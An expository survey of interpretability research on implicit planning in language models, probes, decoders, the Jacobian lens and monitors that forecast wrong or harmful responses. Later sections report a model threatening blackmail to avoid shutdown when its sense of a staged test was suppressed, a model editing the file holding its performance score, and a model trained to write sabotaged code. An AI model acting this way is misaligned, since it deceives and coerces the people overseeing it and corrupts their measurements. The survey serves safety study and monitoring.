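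### "A" or "an" in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar mechanisms in open models, five versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used a separate transcoder for each layer. It takes the input h of the layer's *MLP*, the part that processes each token separately, and calculates

z = f(W_enc·h + b_enc)

Here f sets negative values to zero, and z contains 163,840 features, most of which are zero for any given token. A second set of weights, W_dec, turns z into an approximation of the MLP's output. To change a feature, the researchers edit z to get z′ and add W_dec·(z′ − z) to the MLP's real output.

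Their main test used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. All five models got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. The two smallest always wrote "a", the middle two sometimes wrote "an", and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

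The small models failed even though they could work out the answer. In a parallel task, the prompt said that there were 5 dogs and 4 left, and the model had to complete "Now there" with "is 1". When the researchers supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number. When small models had to choose the verb themselves, they wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They could calculate the number by the time they had to write it, but they didn't use it to choose the verb.

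For the intervention, Hanna and Ameisen picked features that were active at the end of the prompt and associated with the expected noun. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. In the "an" cases, zeroing lowered the probability of the correct article and multiplying raised it sharply, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect in the "a" cases, which makes sense if "a" is the default and a model needs a plan only to depart from it. As a control, they changed randomly chosen features instead. Zeroing these occasionally did harm, but multiplying them didn't help.

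A simpler explanation would be that the vector for "accountant" happens to resemble the vector for "an", so that activating one promotes the other without any preparation. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again while freezing all other features. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying by five now did harm as often as good. Most of the effect therefore seems to pass through other features, such as those for writing "a" or "an". The model might still treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but they argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where changing the planning features also changes the verb.

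This is convincing evidence of planning, but over a very short distance, since only one word separates the prompt from the target. The evidence is weaker in Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la". The researchers found few planning features there, and changing them had little effect. They had more success with ten Chinese sentences that required a particular measure word before the noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping planning features between sentences produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases.

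### Longer plans in couplets and prose

To test planning over a whole line, Hanna and Ameisen had the same models complete 985 couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. They then intervened at the end of the first line to force a different rhyme, multiplying the features for its rhyme sound by −3 and adding those from another couplet at 7 times their usual strength. The two largest models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The researchers compare this with the normal 60%, which somewhat overstates the intervention's success because they intervened only on couplets that the model had rhymed correctly. The result is still evidence of forward planning, although the plan is for a sound such as "-ayed" and not for a particular word.

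They found little backward planning. They took the lines the model wrote with and without steering, removed the last word from each, and had the steered model fill in the missing word. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have chosen that rhyme more often there, but it chose it about equally often for both lines. In the larger models, steering changed the middle of the line more than random sampling would, but the new words didn't make the new rhyme more likely. The results for the two largest models slightly favored backward planning.

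The traced mechanism looks more like improvisation than planning. When the second line is nearly complete, features that mark the approaching end of a line cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Activating these features early made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens too soon. Strongly suppressing them cut the rhyming rate to below 20% on couplets that the models had previously rhymed correctly.

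In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific word, such as "night", that were active before the model wrote it. They amplified these features while the models continued children's stories, to see whether the text would adapt to the word. "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night", and amplifying a feature for "dream" often produced "recurring dream". But even with the largest model, only about 10% of the continuations were coherent, contained the word and adapted the text before it to fit. In the examples given, the models prepared for the word with only a couple of words. This preparation could come from features that promote common phrases, and Hanna and Ameisen say they are rather uncertain about it.

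They suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. The model predicts each token of an existing text. If it wrongly predicts "a", it still receives the text's "an" and can go on to predict "accountant", so the mistake affects only one token. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own responses and has to continue from its own mistaken "a". This might encourage more planning, but the experiments don't test it.

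### The animal task again

Hanna and Ameisen also repeated the animal task of Dong and colleagues, to test whether the hidden state that predicts the animal also determines it. They started with 1,000 story openings and limited each model's data to its four most common animals, which typically left 600 or more openings per model. The probe had 64 intermediate units and read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also tested, F1 was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first. It was close to 0.6 for the Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and below 0.5 for the others.

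The researchers then paired each prompt with a donor prompt that had led to a different animal. At the last token of the prompt, they replaced the hidden states at every layer with the donor's. This guaranteed that the new response would start with the donor's first token, and any later token that attended to the patched position would get the donor's information. If the animal depended on what the probe had read, the model should have switched to the donor's animal. The researchers ran this test on every model except the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Each model switched to the donor's animal in under 10% of cases, and in over 70% of cases the animal didn't change.

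The patch may not have transferred a plan even in the few cases where the animal switched. With four animals, a disturbance that changed the animal at random would produce the donor's animal in about a third of the changes, and a third of 30% is 10%. This comparison is rough because both reported figures are upper limits. Patching in a hidden state from an unrelated prompt would have shown how often disturbance alone changes the animal. Hanna and Ameisen note that the intervention was more effective in Llama-3-8B than in the Qwen3 models, so their result is least secure for the one model that both studies tested.

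They found no sign of backward planning either. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Many animals are small and curious, so even if the model had chosen the fox in advance, it hadn't used the preceding words to set up that choice.

### A rhyme that is decodable but unused

Nicole Ma and Nick Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, combined probing and patching in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. As a control, they first used probes on general text from the Pile, a large public collection, to predict the token the model would write a given number of places ahead. At eight places, the probes did no better than a baseline based on how common each token is. So a hidden state doesn't generally reveal which token comes eight places later.

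The models completed 1,200 couplets, in which the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break. Probes at the line break predicted that word far better than probes on general text had predicted words at the same distance. To see whether the information was concentrated at the line break, Ma and Rui took the accuracy of the probe there and subtracted the accuracy of a probe at the first token of the second line. The difference was clearly above zero for the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models and for all four Gemma-3 models. In Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

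But the line break comes right after the word that sets the rhyme. If attention has copied information about "fright" into the hidden state there, a probe can predict "night" even if the model never uses that information. Ma and Rui therefore patched hidden states between pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". A successful patch from the "fear" line made the model finish the "fright" couplet with "someone would appear". The table shows how often the model used the donor line's rhyme when they replaced one token's hidden states at every layer.

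| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-3-27B. In the other 13 models, it produced the donor's rhyme at most 7% of the time. When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time, the last word had a strong influence in early layers, but this fell sharply around layer 30 as the influence of the line break rose. Patching the line break produced the donor's rhyme most often at layer 33, at a rate of 63% (95% interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because the experiment used only five pairs of lines, with rates from 40% to 90%. Steering vectors, tested on more prompts, showed the same contrast between the largest models of the three families.

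Ma and Rui found five *attention heads* (units that move information between tokens) that carry rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Replacing only what these heads carried produced the donor's rhyme in 57% of cases, about 90% of the peak effect of replacing a whole hidden state.

The same probing result can therefore mean different things in different models. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme is decodable at the line break, but changing the hidden state there has almost no effect. A steering method developed at the line break of Gemma-3-27B would probably fail in Qwen3-32B, even though the probe works in both. Even for Gemma-3-27B, the evidence covers only forward planning, because Ma and Rui scored the rhyme and not whether the earlier words in the line led up to it.

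### Planning in models with 1 billion parameters

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reach a much broader conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and call implicit planning a universal mechanism. Their definition also involves forward and backward planning, but they tested it with steering vectors. For two rhyme sounds, A and B, they averaged the hidden states at the end of 85 first lines with each sound and calculated

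s = 1.5 × (average for B − average for A)

They then added s to the hidden state of a single token, at one layer, while the model processed a new line ending in sound A. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, and most of them produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

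To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues showed the model only the second line, without its last word, and had it fill in that word. Without the first line, the model had no cue to rhyme. Every model still filled in a word with the original rhyme sound more often than chance. For lines written under steering, the effect was about as strong for the new rhyme sound. The models had therefore adapted the middle of the line to the rhyme to some extent.

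### Why the studies disagree

In tests of forward planning, Ma and Rui found, as did Maar and colleagues, that interventions at the last word work in almost every model, while interventions at the line break work in very few. Maar and colleagues count success at the last word as evidence of a plan, but Ma and Rui think the model simply uses the rhyme word while it writes.

Ma and Rui's interpretation seems better for early layers, where steering at the last word usually works. Changing the hidden state of "fright" to that of "fear" in an early layer is much like changing the word in the prompt. Any model that can rhyme will then rhyme with "fear", even if it retrieves the sound only near the end of the line, as Qwen3 seems to do. Successful steering at the line break is stronger evidence of planning, because a line break has no sound of its own, so the model must have moved the information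 there before writing the second line.

By this stricter standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku is in the same group as Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Size alone can't explain why these models differ from the rest, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice the size of either Gemma model and shows no effect at the line break.

The studies also differ in how specific a plan has to be. Lindsey and colleagues injected single words, while Maar and colleagues mostly steered towards a rhyme sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards one of two rhyming words, "light" or "night", they changed its probability by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. Small models may therefore represent the sound of a coming rhyme without representing the specific word.

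The disagreement about backward planning is harder to resolve, because both groups studied couplets by Qwen3 models. Their tests set different standards, however. Maar and colleagues ask whether a line makes its rhyme more likely than chance when nothing else favours that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen ask whether the steered line helps a model produce the new rhyme when steering is already pushing it toward that rhyme. If a line prepares only slightly for its rhyme, the effect could show up in the first test and disappear in the second, because steering accounts for most of the push toward the new rhyme.

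The preparation may also happen only in the last few words. "Bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely, so a model that settled on its rhyme only a few words before the end would also do well when Maar and colleagues removed the last word. In Gemma-2-9B, they found that two attention heads accounted for most of the steering effect in four examples, and that these heads contributed mainly towards the end of the line. This resembles the short-range planning that Hanna and Ameisen saw in "in the night". Applying both tests to the same couplets would show how much disagreement remains.

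Maar and colleagues also report backward planning for "a" and "an" in all 23 models, although the smallest models Hanna and Ameisen tested always wrote "a". Maar and colleagues steered models from answers such as "an eye" towards "a heart", and the article changed with the noun. But they calculated the steering vector from questions that differed in both noun and article, so it may contain a direction for "an" as well as one for "eye". If it does, the change of article doesn't show that the noun caused it. This is less of a problem for Hanna and Ameisen's method because they selected features associated with the noun.

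A small experiment by Maar and colleagues on Gemma-3-27B suggests this concern is justified. They asked questions about how many keys were left, with answers that began "is 1" or "are 3". When the correct answer was 1, steering changed the verb in 53% of cases but never the number. When the correct answer was 3, steering changed the number to 1 in 9% of cases. Adding "is" to the prompt without steering never had this effect, so the steering vector sometimes carries information about the answer too. For the smallest models, the evidence of backward planning is weaker than the word "universal" suggests.

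### What a failed patch leaves open

One could still argue that the model plans in the animal task, since it might rebuild the plan from other tokens. Hanna and Ameisen replaced only the last token of the prompt, so the earlier tokens kept their original hidden states. When writing its response, the model could still draw on the opening of the original story and on any copy of the plan elsewhere in the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that if several features matter, they would need to find and change all of them.

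Models sometimes keep the same information in more than one place. Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens in Gemma-3-27B from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. The model planned its rhymes best with neither blocked and still did well with only one blocked, but it could no longer rhyme well with both blocked. Blocking either one alone would have made that token look unimportant.

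But patching can reveal a place the model relies on even when the same information is available elsewhere. When Ma and Rui patched the line break in Gemma-3-27B, the original rhyme word was still available, yet the donor's rhyme appeared in 67% of cases. If the last token of the prompt played a similar role in the animal task, patching it should have produced the donor's animal much more often than it did. Redundancy matters little for steering, because editing that token rarely changes the animal whether or not the model has a plan elsewhere.

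The reply also combines two possibilities. The model may have chosen the fox while reading the prompt and stored that choice at several tokens, in which case the patch missed a real plan. Or it may have chosen the fox only when it wrote the word, because a fox suited the story. The second possibility is improvisation, even though a probe could still predict the fox from clues in the opening sentence.

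The wording of the prompt makes these explanations testable. The request for a new animal comes after the opening sentence, and a model's hidden state at one token can't depend on later tokens, so any choice made in response to the request must be stored in the few tokens from "animal" onwards. Researchers could patch all of these tokens at once and leave the opening sentence alone. If the original animal still appeared, the model would most likely be choosing it from the story as it writes. If the donor's animal appeared, that would be evidence of a stored plan, although the patched tokens might also carry the donor story's setting. Researchers could separate the two by using donor prompts with similar settings but different animals.

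## What internal readings add to the prompt, the text and the model's own account

A probe's prediction can be useful for monitoring even if the model isn't planning. But an operator who wants to know which animal a story will contain could also guess from the opening sentence, which is easier. *Transparency* here means learning something about a coming response that the operator could not learn more easily from the prompt, the text so far, the model's visible reasoning or its answer to a direct question.

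A model computes its hidden states from the text in front of it, so in principle the text determines everything they contain, and anyone with the text and the model can compute them again. Reading the hidden states can still save work, because the model has already done processing that a simple text classifier can't do.

### Conditional gain

To measure what hidden states add, researchers predict the same property twice, once without them and once with them:

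conditional gain = performance(S + H) − performance(S)

S is everything available without looking inside the model, H is the hidden states, and performance is a score such as accuracy or AUROC.

Suppose a model refuses 500 of 1,000 requests. A probe at the end of the prompt correctly predicts whether the model will refuse in 940 cases, and a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt is right in 930. The probe is right in 925 of those 930 cases and in 15 of the 70 that the classifier gets wrong. Even a combination that always picked the correct prediction when the two disagreed would be right in only 945 cases, so the probe adds at most 1.5 percentage points to the classifier's accuracy. A worse probe, right in only 700 cases, could add more if those included 50 of the classifier's 70 mistakes.

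### Detecting errors in finished answers

Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured the conditional gain for two cybersecurity tasks in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the first task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and recalls its catalogue number. An answer counts as wrong only if it contains a number that doesn't exist, so a real but incorrect number passes. The second task is a multiple-choice test.

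The baseline S combines five kinds of evidence: the answer itself, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and signals from the generation process. These signals include the probabilities of the answer tokens and the agreement between six responses to the same prompt. The researchers trained one classifier on each kind of evidence and another to combine the five scores. The version with hidden states adds a sixth score from a linear probe about 70% of the way through the model. The table shows the AUROC for each.

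| Model and task | S | H alone | S + H | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response in S | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

All five gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. The abstract gives the gains as about 0.004 and 0.039, but the two Qwen gains in the table, 0.002 and 0.029, come from the main analysis, which the researchers fixed before looking at the labels. They treat the Llama results as exploratory.

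The probe scores highest on its own for catalogue numbers, but this is also where it adds least to the other evidence. A classifier that saw only the number in Qwen's answer already scored 0.983, which left little to improve. That classifier may have memorised which numbers are fake, because Qwen's 693 faulty answers contain only 238 different invented numbers, and the same number can occur in both training and test data. When the researchers kept invented numbers from appearing in both, the gain from the probe rose to 0.014, but they could no longer show that all the evidence together, including hidden states, beat a classifier that saw only the number.

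Hidden states helped about equally in both tasks, measured by how much of the gap between the baseline's AUROC and a perfect 1 they closed. In the catalogue task, they closed about 14% of the gap for both models. In the multiple-choice task, with the full response in the baseline, they closed about 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama. The tasks look more different when compared by raw AUROC.

The gain depends heavily on what goes into S. Llama usually explains its choice, with a median response of 886 characters, but the first multiple-choice baseline included only the text of the chosen option. Adding the explanation cut the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing the generation signals increased the gain. For Qwen, it rose to 0.257 because the baseline fell to 0.568. The combined detector also fell, from 0.849 to 0.825, so comparing only the gains would favor the worse detector.

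The choice of probe also matters. When Li, Ma and Wang replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, Qwen's multiple-choice gain fell to 0.0045, with an interval that included zero. One of the alternative linear probes gave a slightly negative estimate for catalogue numbers. These results don't show that the hidden states lacked useful information, since another probe found some.

Even when the gain is small, the probe can take much less computation. The baseline needs several responses per prompt, while the probe needs one answer and a hidden state the model has already computed. On the multiple-choice task, the probe alone matched or beat the whole baseline. On the catalogue task, looking at the number took less computation and was more accurate.

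Li, Ma and Wang took the hidden states from the tokens of a finished answer, so these were not planning probes. Before the model starts writing, both S and H contain less information, so the gain from an early reading could be larger or smaller than the one they measured.

### Comparing detectors on more kinds of task

Two narrow tasks may not be representative. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors of false or unsupported answers on 17 datasets, from trivia to code and tool use. They sorted the detectors by the access each one needs. *Black-box* detectors use only text, *gray-box* detectors also use token probabilities, and *white-box* detectors use hidden states or other internal signals. GPT-4o-mini labelled each response by comparing it with reference answers.

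On average, greater access to the model made little difference. For Llama-3.2-3B, the mean AUROC was 0.661 for black-box detectors, 0.665 for gray-box ones and 0.659 for white-box ones. But the white-box average includes some weak methods, and an operator would choose a specific detector, so the next table compares the best detector without internal access to the best one with it.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, output only | Llama-3.1-8B, internal | Qwen3-8B, output only | Qwen3-8B, internal |
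|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| School mathematics | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Theorem-based science | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Code | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Tool use | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

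The best internal detector does better in 13 of the 16 comparisons, most clearly on tool use. Picking the best detectors after seeing the scores overstates how well both sides would perform in practice, since no operator knows in advance which detector will do best on a new task.

Training may explain part of the internal detectors' advantage. Several of the strongest ones learn from examples, while the gray-box detectors need no training. A trained classifier might also make better use of token probabilities, as it did in the cybersecurity experiments. OpenHalDet also scores each detector separately, so it doesn't measure conditional gain. A probe scoring 0.82 might find the same errors as a probability-based detector scoring 0.76, or different ones.

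The benchmark also includes two methods that ask the model about its own answer. The first has the model state its confidence in words. The second asks whether the answer is true and uses the probability the model gives to the word "False". For Qwen3-8B on question answering, the first method scored 0.62 and the second scored 0.77, the best result without internal access. But for Llama-3.1-8B on multilingual questions, the second method scored 0.50, no better than guessing. Chat models are also poor at estimating the length of their own answers. So whether a probe beats the model's own account depends on the model, the property and how the model is asked.

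### A decoder that answers questions about hidden states

A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect. An auditor may not know in advance what to look for, and might prefer to ask open questions about a hidden state, such as "What is the model's goal?". In *LATENTQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a second language model, the *decoder*, to answer such questions.

The researchers made training examples by putting an instruction before an ordinary request, such as telling the model to be a pirate before asking it what colour the sky is. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote questions and answers about the resulting behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The researchers then ran the text through Llama-3-8B and saved the hidden states from layer 15. They inserted these states at the bottom of the decoder, which began as a copy of the same model,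 and trained it to answer the questions correctly. The 16,732 examples covered goals, personas and facts stated in the prompt.

If the decoder received the hidden states for the word "pirate", it could copy the word. In some examples, the researchers therefore withheld the instruction's hidden states and supplied only those of the later request, which contain some information about the instruction because of attention.

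Unlike a planning probe's labels, many of the decoder's labels come from example responses written by o1-preview rather than Llama, so they describe how a model should behave under a given instruction. The decoder learns to infer instructions and their likely consequences, and it may miss the cases an auditor would care about most, in which the model is about to depart from its instructions.

In one test, the researchers secretly told Llama to pretend to be a particular person. The decoder received only the hidden states from the user's messages and had to identify the person. For comparison, GPT-4 received the whole conversation, including Llama's replies. The decoder beat GPT-4 by 2.7 percentage points on a list that mixed fictional characters, politicians and scientists, and by 18.7 points on a list of scientists only. In one conversation, Llama mentioned a codebreaker, which fits both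 Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. The decoder answered that the persona's main discovery was information theory, which points to Shannon.

This is good evidence that hidden states can reveal something a reader of the conversation would miss. But a developer could find out this sort of thing by reading the system prompt.

A second test asked for facts about a subject, such as the currency of a country described in a text. For currencies, the decoder was right 87% of the time and a linear probe 18%. Across six kinds of fact, the decoder's average lead was 32 points, although the probe did better on athletes' positions. However, the decoder is itself a language model, so if it can identify Italy from a hidden state, it can supply "euro" from what it learned in training. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it draws on this prior knowledge, so a correct answer doesn't show that the hidden state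 contained the currency.

The decoder can also help control a model. The researchers choose a question and a desired answer, calculate what change to the hidden state would make that answer more likely, and adjust the model's weights to produce that change. To reduce bias, they used the instruction to be an unbiased person, and the share of sentence pairs in which Llama favoured the stereotyped version fell from 64.3% to 60.9%, where 50% would mean no preference. In the first version of the paper (2024), the method was slightly better than a simpler steering technique at making text negative in sentiment and clearly worse at making it positive.

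### A lens that lists words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) read the hidden states of Claude, Anthropic's model, without training a decoder. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

A *Jacobian* is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the last layer changes when one slightly changes each number in an earlier layer. For each layer ℓ, the researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 texts, over the positions t in each text and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

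J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read a hidden state h, the method multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual final step to score every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. Averaging over many texts is meant to pick out concepts that the model could put into words in general, not just those that affect the next word in one context.

To test whether the model uses the concepts that the lens shows, the researchers swapped one concept for another. They measured how strongly the hidden state pointed in the direction of each of two words, then exchanged the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6. On 50 questions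 with an unstated middle step like this one, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The direction for "spider" might already contain part of the direction for "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the middle step with swaps of the answer and found that the middle step mattered earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number.

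The researchers also built probes for the middle steps without using the lens, and split each probe's direction into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they stopped the remainder from affecting the readable part, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

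The lens can also detect a latent plan in the strict sense. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", it showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap changed both the rhyme and the word before it, so the model planned both forward and backward. But this is only one example, and the preparation is as short as in the open models' couplets.

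However, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. More importantly, the model often relies on information that the lens doesn't show. For example, when Claude continues a passage with lines of limited width, it breaks the lines in about the right place, although no number appears in the reading. The number appears if the researchers ask for the width. The absence of a word from the reading is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

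### Can a reading in words be made up?

A decoder can invent a motive because it produces a fluent answer to any question, even one about something the hidden state doesn't represent. A probe for refusals can also be wrong, but it can't make this kind of error. Pan and colleagues warned in 2024 that they might be training the decoder to hallucinate, since nobody knows the true meaning of a hidden state. In the later version of their paper, they reply that a decoder that made things up could not do so well on tests with known answers, or steer a model towards new behaviour.

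The first reply shows that the decoder's answers aren't always fabricated. It is weaker evidence that the decoder is right about a question whose answer nobody knows, such as whether the model has a hidden goal. The decoder may be accurate on personas, which resemble its training data, and still produce unfounded answers about anything else. The second reply is also limited, because the steering method adjusts the model's weights until the decoder produces the desired answer. If the model's behaviour also changes, the decoder must be responding to something relevant, but its description of an unmodified model could still be wrong.

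Some simple controls would help. Researchers could ask the decoder about the persona when there is none and count how often it names one. They could ask the same question with hidden states from another conversation, which should change the answer. They could also train an identical decoder on the words of the conversation instead of the hidden states. The difference in performance between the two decoders would be the conditional gain. GPT-4 is only a rough substitute for the second decoder because it wasn't trained on the task.

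The Jacobian lens is less open to this objection because it only ranks words and isn't trained to tell a plausible story. But people may infer one from the words. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As the model reads the emails, the lens shows "leverage", "blackmail" and "survival", but Sonnet 4.5 never attempts blackmail in this test. The words could easily be mistaken for a plan, but "blackmail" may reflect what the emails suggest, or an option that the model rejects. In other experiments, mentioning a concept could make it appear in the reading almost as strongly as instructing the model to concentrate on it.

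An intervention can separate these explanations better than the words. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar concepts, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on treating the test as staged. An evaluator could not have learned this from the behaviour alone.

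### Hidden states and visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. When this text is informative, reading it takes less work than reading hidden states and requires no access to the model's internals. It belongs in S because a baseline that uses it poorly can exaggerate the advantage of hidden states, as in the logic-question experiment.

Internal readings should add the most where the model takes a step without writing it down. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it answered 49 directly, but the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. The lens would have added little if the model had written out these steps. They also told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", although the copied sentence gave no sign of the calculation.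 This is a good test of the lens, but it shows little about what the lens can add, because the prompt already stated the calculation.

Anthropic gives two examples closer to what a safety monitor would need. In one, an audit of Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. The edit was visible in the transcript, so a monitor that read the model's actions could have caught it too. The reading mainly supports interpreting the edit as deliberate.

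In the other example, researchers had trained a model to write subtly sabotaged code. At the start of the model's response to an ordinary coding request, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". It showed nothing similar for the original model. Neither the request nor the start of the response revealed the sabotage, so the reading does seem to add early information here. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the summary gives no false-alarm rate, so it isn't clear how often these words would appear when a harmless model writes, say, a fraud detector.

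A fair test would compare a monitor given the prompt, the visible reasoning and the response so far with a second monitor given the same material plus the internal readings. The second monitor would probably do only slightly better on models that write out their reasoning in full. Its advantage could grow if later models wrote shorter or less candid reasoning, because the material both monitors share would be less informative.

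### Who sees the readings

How much a reading adds also depends on who receives it. The developer has the system prompt, the hidden states and the labelled data needed to train a probe. An outside auditor may have only some of these, and a user usually sees only the response. If Llama has been instructed to pretend to be a particular person, a reading that identifies the person would be new information to a user but not to the developer who wrote the instruction.

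Internal readings would therefore be most useful to the people with the least information, who also have the least access to them. Anthropic has released code for its lens and helped to set up a public demonstration for open models, but outsiders need its cooperation to use the lens on Claude. An auditor who receives only a list of words can't run the controls above, so the developer would need to provide the hidden states or run interventions on the auditor's behalf. A user might get something simpler, such as a warning that an answer is likely to be wrong, which the developer could add without revealing anything else about the model.

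Wider access creates a privacy problem. The persona test shows that hidden states from one part of a conversation can reveal confidential instructions from another. They can also reveal things about the user. Pan and colleagues suggest using a decoder to identify the model's biases about a user and to predict how its belief about the user's gender will affect its answers. Such inferences may be sensitive even when they are wrong. Deleting a conversation but keeping its hidden states would offer limited protection, since a decoder trained later could extract information that nobody had thought to look for.

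Readings can also create records about people that the conversation doesn't contain. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user mentions taking a dose of medicine without seeming to realise it is dangerous, and the lens shows "WARNING" before the model replies. A system could use this reading to give better advice, but an operator who stored it would also have a health flag on that user, regardless of what the model wrote.

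## Forecasting an undesired response at the start

A harmful prompt doesn't always lead to a harmful response. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave two open models the same 550 harmful prompts from the HarmEval benchmark and had three other language models judge the responses. All three judges found harm in 159 of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 9 of those from Qwen3-8B, which refuses more often. Blocking all 550 prompts would have stopped hundreds of harmless responses from either model.

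A harmless-looking prompt can also lead to a harmful response, for example when a user disguises a request for dangerous instructions as role-play. To forecast harmful responses, researchers therefore have to label the finished response rather than the prompt.

A monitor can forecast harm, wrong answers, broken formats or needless refusals at the end of the prompt or after the first token of the response. That token can already reveal part of the outcome, since many refusals start with "I".

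### When to accept a forecast

Dhananjay Ashok and Jonathan May tested forecasts made at the end of the prompt in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B is given a question with two options, writes a short explanation and then picks an option. A linear probe uses the hidden state of the last prompt token at layer 18 of 32 to predict which option the model will pick, correct or not.

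The probes beat guessing on all eight multiple-choice datasets, but their accuracy varied a lot. Ashok and May therefore accept a forecast only when the probe is confident enough. They set the threshold with a procedure based on *conformal prediction*, a family of methods for calibrating a classifier's confidence:

1. They train the probe on some prompts and keep others for calibration.
2. For each calibration prompt, they record the probe's most probable outcome, its probability, and whether the model did what the probe predicted.
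3. They find the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the forecasts at or above it were right.
4. For a new prompt, the system accepts the forecast if its probability reaches the threshold. Otherwise it defers, which means that the model writes its response as usual. If no threshold reaches 90%, the system always defers.

Suppose there are 12 calibration prompts. The ten most confident forecasts have probabilities from 0.80 to 0.99, and nine of them are right. The other two, at 0.70 and 0.60, are wrong. A threshold of 0.80 gives 90% accuracy, while 0.70 would give 9 out of 11, or 82%. The system therefore uses 0.80 and defers on a new prompt if the probe's highest probability is 0.75.

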